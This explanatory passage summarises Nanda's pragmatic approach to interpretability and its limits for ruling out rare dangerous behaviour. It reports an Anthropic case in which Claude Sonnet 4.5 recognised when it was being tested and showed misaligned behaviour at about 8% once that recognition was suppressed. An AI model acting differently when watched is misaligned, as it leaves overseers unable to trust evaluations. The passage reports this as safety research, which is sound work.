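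*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse engineering. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and now judges research by whether it helps with measurable safety-related tasks. Research aimed at understanding can be tested with a falsifiable prediction, like the one about long nested lists. The team doesn't recommend GPT-2 Small as a default model to study, because its quirks may not carry over to the strongest models.

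*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of any component to discover that the tests had been misleading.

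Nanda had already lowered his hopes for full reverse engineering by July 2025, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him. According to the episode's summary, identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other methods fill the gaps. This is plausible for finding problems, since one successful intervention can show that a problem exists. It is less convincing for ruling problems out, because a rare and dangerous behaviour could depend on the concepts the method misses. The experiment with Sonnet 4.5 exposed misaligned behaviour the original tests had missed, but it couldn't rule out more.
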